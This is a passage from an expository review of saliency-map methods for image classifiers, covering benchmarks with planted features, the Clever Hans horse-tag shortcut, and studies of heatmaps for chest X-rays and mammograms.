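| SmoothGrad | 0.181 | 0.165 | 0.242 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.218 | 0.048 | 0.540 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.113 | 0.014 | 0.098 |
| AGOP-Global | 0.235 | 0.337 | 0.080 |

AGOP-Global, one of Katakam's own methods, averages the squared gradients over the training images, so it gives every image the same map. It did best on the multiplied task because the shape was always in the same place, and it failed when the shape moved. Grad-CAM was unlikely to do well on such small images because the layer it used had only 3 × 3 positions.

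On the multiplied task, integrated gradients found the shape less often than random maps did, yet it had the best insertion score, 0.636. AGOP-Global, whose maps overlapped the shape seven times as much, scored 0.621. The insertion score may have been misleading because it relies on unnatural images. Alternatively, since the networks in these experiments were only 80 to 94 per cent accurate, this one may also have responded to background pixels that don't predict the class. Integrated gradients would then be partly right about which pixels the network used, and would count as wrong only because the answer key contains just the shape. Checking that the label depends on the shape doesn't rule this out.

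Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, used known answers to grade measures of faithfulness. They placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds carried no information about the class, and the networks were about 99 per cent accurate. They made maps with ten methods and checked which measures agreed with how well the maps matched the shapes.

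A popular measure called Average Drop agreed least with the answer key. It dims each pixel according to the map and records how far the class probability falls, so a map that marks the whole image as important gets a perfect score. ROAD, which compares removing the most and the least important pixels, did better. ARCC, which Domeniconi and colleagues built by combining ROAD with two other measures, did best, though on a second artificial dataset it did about as well as ROAD alone. Their answer key assumes that the network uses the whole shape. If the network recognises a triangle by one corner, a map that correctly marks only that corner would get a low score.

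### Do the results carry over to natural features?

Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, though passing an easy test doesn't guarantee passing harder ones. Kim and colleagues also see their results as a rough upper limit on how well the methods would work in practice. When they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results fell well below the 50 per cent threshold, even for rules with a single object.

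It isn't always clear which test is easier. Katakam orders the four tasks from easiest to hardest and puts the moving shape after the multiplied one, yet integrated gradients did far better on the moving shape. Some failures also come from the artificial set-up. For example, Grad-CAM's coarse grid is a much bigger handicap on an 8 × 8 image than on a large photograph.

Success can also be misleading. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of network on pictures of cats and dogs, some with a translucent watermark. The watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats for the first kind, on half of each for the second, and on none for the third. The first kind learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. It ranked a random dog above a random cat 92 per cent of the time, but only 79 per cent once the watermark was equally common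 on both.

All five attribution methods tested, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, highlighted the watermark in all three kinds of network. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the importance assigned to its area, while its link to the class in training explained at most 3 per cent. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector. If only the first kind of network had been tested, the methods would have appeared to find the shortcut, even though they also highlight the watermark in the other two kinds.

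Clark and colleagues conclude that visible structure in the image affects the maps more than what the network has learned does. Some of the highlighting may be faithful for the networks that had never seen a watermark, because watermarks made them less accurate and so did affect their output. The networks trained with watermarks on half of each class are better evidence for the conclusion, since their accuracy hardly depended on whether the test images had watermarks. But these networks might still use the watermarked pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal behind it, as the second sensor is used in Haufe and colleagues' example. The study also used absolute values, which hide any difference in sign between the networks.

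Researchers also know where to look for planted features, unlike natural ones. According to *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), methods that find shortcuts people already suspect seem to do poorly on unexpected ones.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a saliency method before relying on its maps of a real network. Developers would plant a known feature in data like their own, train a network that has to use it, and check that the method highlights it. The watermark results suggest also testing the method on a second network, trained on images in which the same feature appears equally often in every class. If the method highlights the feature just as strongly in this second network, highlighting it in the real network is little evidence of a shortcut.

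## Can saliency maps find faults in models used in practice?

A saliency map exposed a well-known shortcut in an image recognition model that nobody had tampered with. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs covering 20 classes. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that describes an image by statistics of its local features. Both recognised horses well in the test images.

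### The horse and the tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues made maps for both classifiers with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The deep network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider. For some pictures, the older model's maps highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the pictures were collected automatically from the photo site Flickr, and the horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark.

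The bright corner alone didn't prove that the older model used the tag, since LRP could have highlighted it by mistake. Altering the pictures showed that the map was right and that the model was wrongly relying on the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older model's prediction weakened considerably. The deep network's prediction hardly changed, so the altered pictures were still recognizable as horses to another classifier. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

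Researchers call such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that Hans relied on the questioner's facial expressions and couldn't answer when he couldn't see the face. Another model later relied on the same watermark. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), a network learned to identify photographs of horses as unusual among other photographs, and its maps highlighted watermarks as well as bars, grids and fences.

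The deep network in the original study also relied on a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so non-square ones had to be padded at the borders, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network learned to use this padding as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut. They found it with SpRAy, a procedure that groups the maps of many images by similarity. The aeroplane maps fell into clearly separate groups, one of which highlighted the padding. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

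*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* points out that in an extreme case, such as the copyright tag, a single test image can be enough to reveal a shortcut. A tag is small and obviously has nothing to do with horses, but the padding looked like sky, and finding it took a comparison of many maps.

### Better networks without better maps

Medical researchers have often used saliency maps to explain why a network does badly at a new hospital. If the map highlights a patient's shoulder instead of the lungs, the network has supposedly learned a shortcut. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) started from this assumption and tested it in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. If it were right, training methods that make a network generalise better should also move its maps towards the relevant regions.

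The researchers began with artificial images that contained one or two crosses, and the network had to tell how many. In the training images, a small square always appeared in the bottom left corner with one cross and in the bottom right corner with two. They swapped the corners in the test images. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The ordinary network scored 0 because it had learned only the position of the square, which now indicated the wrong answer in every test image.

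Another network was trained on images in which everything except the crosses and their immediate surroundings was scrambled, so it could not learn the shortcut. It generalised well to the unscrambled test images. Yet its maps still marked the square, so someone who saw only the maps would have rejected a good network.

Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned from the crosses also respond to similar shapes elsewhere, such as the edges of the square. If so, the map may be correct, because the square can contribute to the scores without changing which image ranks higher. For example, if the square adds 0.5 to the score in either corner, two images with scores of 3 and 1 get 3.5 and 1.5.

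The two medical tasks used chest X-rays. In one, the network had to detect an enlarged heart. Ninety per cent of the sick patients in the training set came from one of two hospital collections, and in the test set the proportions were reversed. In the other, it had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the view, meaning whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. The researchers compared ordinary training with several methods that discourage a network from using anything outside a marked region:

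- Scrambling trains the network on images whose pixels outside the region are shuffled.
- ActDiff shows the network the full image, but penalises it if its internal features differ from those for the scrambled copy.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell these two sets of features apart, and trains the first to prevent it.
- GradMask penalises large derivatives outside the region.

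The overlap in this table is between the region and the brightest pixels of an integrated gradients map. An overlap of 1 would be a perfect match. All figures are averages over ten networks.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Scrambling | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
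| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from far below chance to 0.68, but the maps moved even further from the areas that radiologists had marked. GradMask slightly increased the overlap with those areas, but the network did no better than guessing. For the heart, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the AUC and the overlap, while scrambling gave the best AUC with little change in the maps.

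Viviano and colleagues conclude that the cause of poor generalisation "may not always be spatially defined". For example, a different X-ray machine can change the brightness or contrast of the whole picture, and a map of locations has no obvious way to show that. They now doubt that saliency maps can show whether a network has learned features specific to its training data.

The experiment doesn't show whether the saliency method or the network caused the mismatch. A network could use a shortcut inside the marked region, because all these training methods allow it. In the heart task, the region was only a circle that left out the edges of the picture, so a large overlap doesn't mean the network used the heart. In the pneumonia task, the overlap was only 0.10 even for networks trained without the shortcut, which leaves little room for differences. The researchers also caution that they used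 small samples and large shifts between training and test data. Their results are strong evidence against judging how well a network generalises by whether its map agrees with an expert, but weaker evidence about whether the maps were faithful.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A developer who receives a finished network usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied how much this matters in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

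They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, which the network sorted by age group, the tag appeared only on children who hadn't reached puberty. To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they pasted it onto other X-rays and counted how often the answer changed to "pre-puberty". They classed a network as a shortcut network if its answer changed more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if its answer changed less than 10 per cent of the time for every planted signal.

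They then compared maps using SSIM, where 1 means identical. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network's map of a tagged image, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
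| Maps of an untagged image from the two networks | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps can find a visible tag if the user has a tagged image. But the values in the second row are nearly as high, so the maps also mark the tag for networks that ignore it. For the blurred background, no method reliably revealed the shortcut, even when the researchers knew about it.

The last row represents a user who doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at images without one. The researchers conclude that the maps give this user no warning. With guided backpropagation, the two networks' maps were much alike. With the other methods, the maps were only weakly similar, but a user usually has no normal network for comparison.

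In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested whether such differences contain useful information. For each planted shortcut in two sets of images of simple shapes, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without. They trained another classifier to use the maps to tell the two kinds of network apart, then tested it on maps from networks it hadn't seen. With integrated gradients, it was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time on one set and at least 98 per cent on the other, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It often succeeded even on images without the shortcut, whose maps showed nothing a person would recognise as a warning.

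So the maps can contain more information than people can see. But the classifier had been trained on dozens of networks with the exact shortcut it had to detect, whereas a human viewer didn't know what the shortcut was. A developer who could train such a classifier would already know what to test for.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants knew about the possible shortcuts and others didn't. Each saw the predictions either alone or with one kind of explanation. One of these was TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user supplies as a set of example images. The median ratings were:

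| Explanation | Normal network, not warned | Shortcut network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Shortcut network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

With SmoothGrad maps, people rated the shortcut network one point lower than the normal one, so the maps raised some doubt. But they still gave it a 3, which is not a rejection, and the warning didn't lower the rating further. Only people who knew about the shortcuts and had TCAV clearly rejected the shortcut network. SmoothGrad maps had more effect in the earlier study with 54 testers, probably because the shortcut there was the background, which filled most of the picture.

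### Chest X-rays and radiologists

Several large vendors of chest X-ray software use heatmaps to show doctors where a finding is. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven attribution methods with radiologists on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines of the findings. Other radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. As in the pointing game, a map scored a hit if its brightest pixel fell inside the reference outline.

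Grad-CAM with the DenseNet-121 network generally did best, but its hit rate was 29 per cent lower than the radiologists' on average, and 66 per cent lower for lung lesions. Its overlap with the reference outline was 27 per cent lower than theirs on average, although it was higher for two findings. The comparison included only findings that the network had detected, so missed diagnoses don't explain the gap.

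The network detected medical devices, such as tubes and wires, with an AUC of 0.969, yet the brightest pixel in the Grad-CAM map fell on the device only 36 per cent of the time. The cause is hard to find. Grad-CAM may have been too coarse to follow a thin wire, or the network may have recognised patients with devices by other signs, in which case the map correctly highlighted other areas.

Saporta and colleagues suspect that the method is at fault, because Grad-CAM's grid of 14 × 14 values has to cover an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. The maps were indeed worse for small, elongated and irregular findings. But a small lesion can also be harder for the network to use, so the researchers acknowledge that they can't say whether the models or the maps are failing. They are most worried that a hospital will reject a sound network because of a bad map.

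In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (November 2026) tested whether a map can warn a doctor that a particular diagnosis is wrong. They trained DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested both at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, on 303,768 decisions per network. On 520 findings from Stanford, Grad-CAM's brightest point was in the right place 57.5 per cent of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1 per cent for the transformer, compared with 88.8 per cent for radiologists.

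To measure a map's plausibility, the researchers divided the share of its importance that fell on the chest by the chest's share of the picture. They then checked how often this number was higher for a correct positive diagnosis than for a false alarm, and did the same with the network's confidence. A useless warning signal would score 0.5. For DenseNet-121, the results were:

| Test site | Map's focus on the chest | Network's confidence |
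|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The model's confidence was modestly informative about its errors everywhere, while the saliency map was informative only in Hanoi. Combining the two didn't help. At the training hospital, predictions whose maps focused more on the chest were wrong slightly more often after accounting for confidence, so the combined detector learned to treat focus on the chest as a sign of error. In Hanoi, more focus on the chest went with fewer errors, and adding the map made the detector worse.

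LIME and SHAP maps showed a similar change between hospitals, so Chapagai and colleagues attribute the change to the network and the hospital rather than to Grad-CAM. Much of the change probably came from the mix of findings at each hospital, since the relation was weak within individual findings.

A false alarm can have a plausible map even when the saliency method works correctly, because the network may have based its prediction on the chest and still been wrong. For DenseNet-121, the values of the underlying map, including the negative ones that Grad-CAM removes, add up to the class score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. A confident false alarm therefore has strong evidence somewhere in the image, usually in the chest, just as a correct diagnosis does. The measure is also crude, because a map that highlights the wrong lung can still get a high value.

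The study also found a serious fault that radiologists could not have discovered even by inspecting every heatmap. With thresholds set at the training hospital, DenseNet-121 detected 42 per cent of oedema cases there but under 1 per cent at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford patients fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83, so the main problem was the threshold.

### When doctors judge the maps

Researchers still often ask doctors whether the maps look right. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 maps of correct predictions by a chest X-ray classifier. They found that 95 per cent at least partly matched the expected region, and rated the maps' plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average. Because the review included no maps of wrong predictions, the ratings can't show whether a plausible map is a reason to trust the diagnosis. The results of Chapagai and colleagues suggest that maps of wrong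 predictions often look just as plausible.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with Grad-CAM maps, and that they read about 25 per cent faster. However, they assessed the same scans first without the maps and then with them, so some of the improvement may come from seeing each scan twice. To measure what the maps add, a study would need to give one group of doctors only the network's answers and another group the answers with the maps. It would also need to include enough wrong answers to test whether the maps help doctors reject them.

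### Tracing the cause in mammograms

Unlike most medical studies, the mammography audit by Jaheen includes controls that help to separate the method's errors from the network's. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many tumours do, so it can hide them. Jaheen made maps for three network architectures, using 1,345 images with a known cancer. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on or near the cancer in 58 per cent of the images of less dense breasts and 44 per cent of the images of dense breasts. Integrated gradients and occlusion had similar gaps.

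Some of the difference came from the cancers. In dense breasts, 59 per cent of the lesions were calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks), compared with 32 per cent in non-dense breasts. All three methods located calcifications less well than solid lumps. After Jaheen adjusted for this and other differences between the cases, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients highlighted the cancer, relative to the rest of the breast, about as strongly in both groups. Occlusion still showed a clear gap, mostly in one architecture, but the gap was no longer significant in an analysis that adjusted each method separately.

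Three controls addressed the cause of the original gaps:

- A simple filter that marks small bright spots, without using any network, also did worse in dense breasts. Its gap was smaller than those of the saliency methods, so the image alone doesn't explain them.
- Grad-CAM maps of networks with random weights had no gap, nor did integrated gradients maps of the one random architecture tested. The gap therefore depends on what the networks learned.
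- Filling in the cancer with surrounding tissue lowered the network's score less in dense breasts, even after subtracting the effect of filling in other areas of the same shape.

Jaheen concludes that the maps were worse in dense breasts partly because the networks relied less on the cancer there. This is much better evidence than a comparison with radiologists' outlines alone. In the last control, though, the fill is often as white as the cancer in dense tissue, so the score may fall less simply because the edit changed the image less. Using several kinds of fill would help to rule this out. The study also used a single collection of digitised film images, so the result may not hold for modern digital mammograms.

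### Suspect with a map, test with a change

The horse study suggests a way to use maps that doesn't require trusting them:

1. Make maps of many images and look for groups that highlight something unexpected. To check a suspected shortcut, include images that contain it and explain the class it would favour.
2. Turn the suspicion into a testable claim, such as "the hospital's tag raises the score for pneumonia".
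3. Remove the tag from images that have it and add it to images that don't. Make edits of the same size elsewhere as a control.
4. If the suspected cause has no location, such as the type of X-ray machine, retrain the network on data in which it is equally common in every class. Compare the old and new networks on the same fresh images.

Suppose adding the tag changes 85 of 100 diagnoses, while adding a blank label of the same size changes 3. Then the network relies on the tag, whatever the map highlights. If both edits instead change about 3, the tag has little effect on the diagnoses, and a map that highlights it isn't evidence of a shortcut. Retraining can show that an imbalance in the data caused the poor performance, but not which pixels the original network used.

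Current guidance for pathology recommends much the same approach. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed over 100 studies of networks that analyse tissue slides. They consider heatmaps valuable for exploring and debugging a model, but insufficient for clinical use or regulatory approval. They want researchers to alter a highlighted region, preferably by blurring it or filling it with neighbouring tissue instead of a solid colour, and measure the effect before claiming that the region drives a diagnosis. They also want researchers to test whether the explanation holds across hospitals, scanners and stains, which few studies have done.

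They advise reporting a gradient-based map together with one made by altering the image. If the two disagree, one of the methods may be wrong, or the case may be ambiguous and need a pathologist's review, but the disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which. They treat agreement as stronger evidence, but different methods can share a mistake, as the experiment with watermarked cats and dogs suggests.

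Others would give up on maps for some of these purposes. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* suggests that detecting unknown shortcuts may need a completely different kind of method. Chapagai and colleagues would monitor a deployed classifier by its confidence. Checking maps at a new hospital requires labelled cases from that hospital, and they argue that those cases are better used to adjust the classifier's thresholds. *MedicalPatchNet* builds the explanation into a chest X-ray classifier that works patch by patch. This can remove the doubt about whether a separate explanation method misrepresents the network, but the network may still have learned a shortcut.

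The critics can also point out that the decisive tests don't need a map, since anyone who suspects a tag can paste it onto an image and see whether the model's output changes. But someone has to suspect the tag first, and in the horse study that suspicion came from a heatmap. The case for keeping maps is therefore stronger during development, when checking a false lead takes only a few extra tests, than at the bedside, where a doctor has to decide about one patient and usually has no time to test anything.
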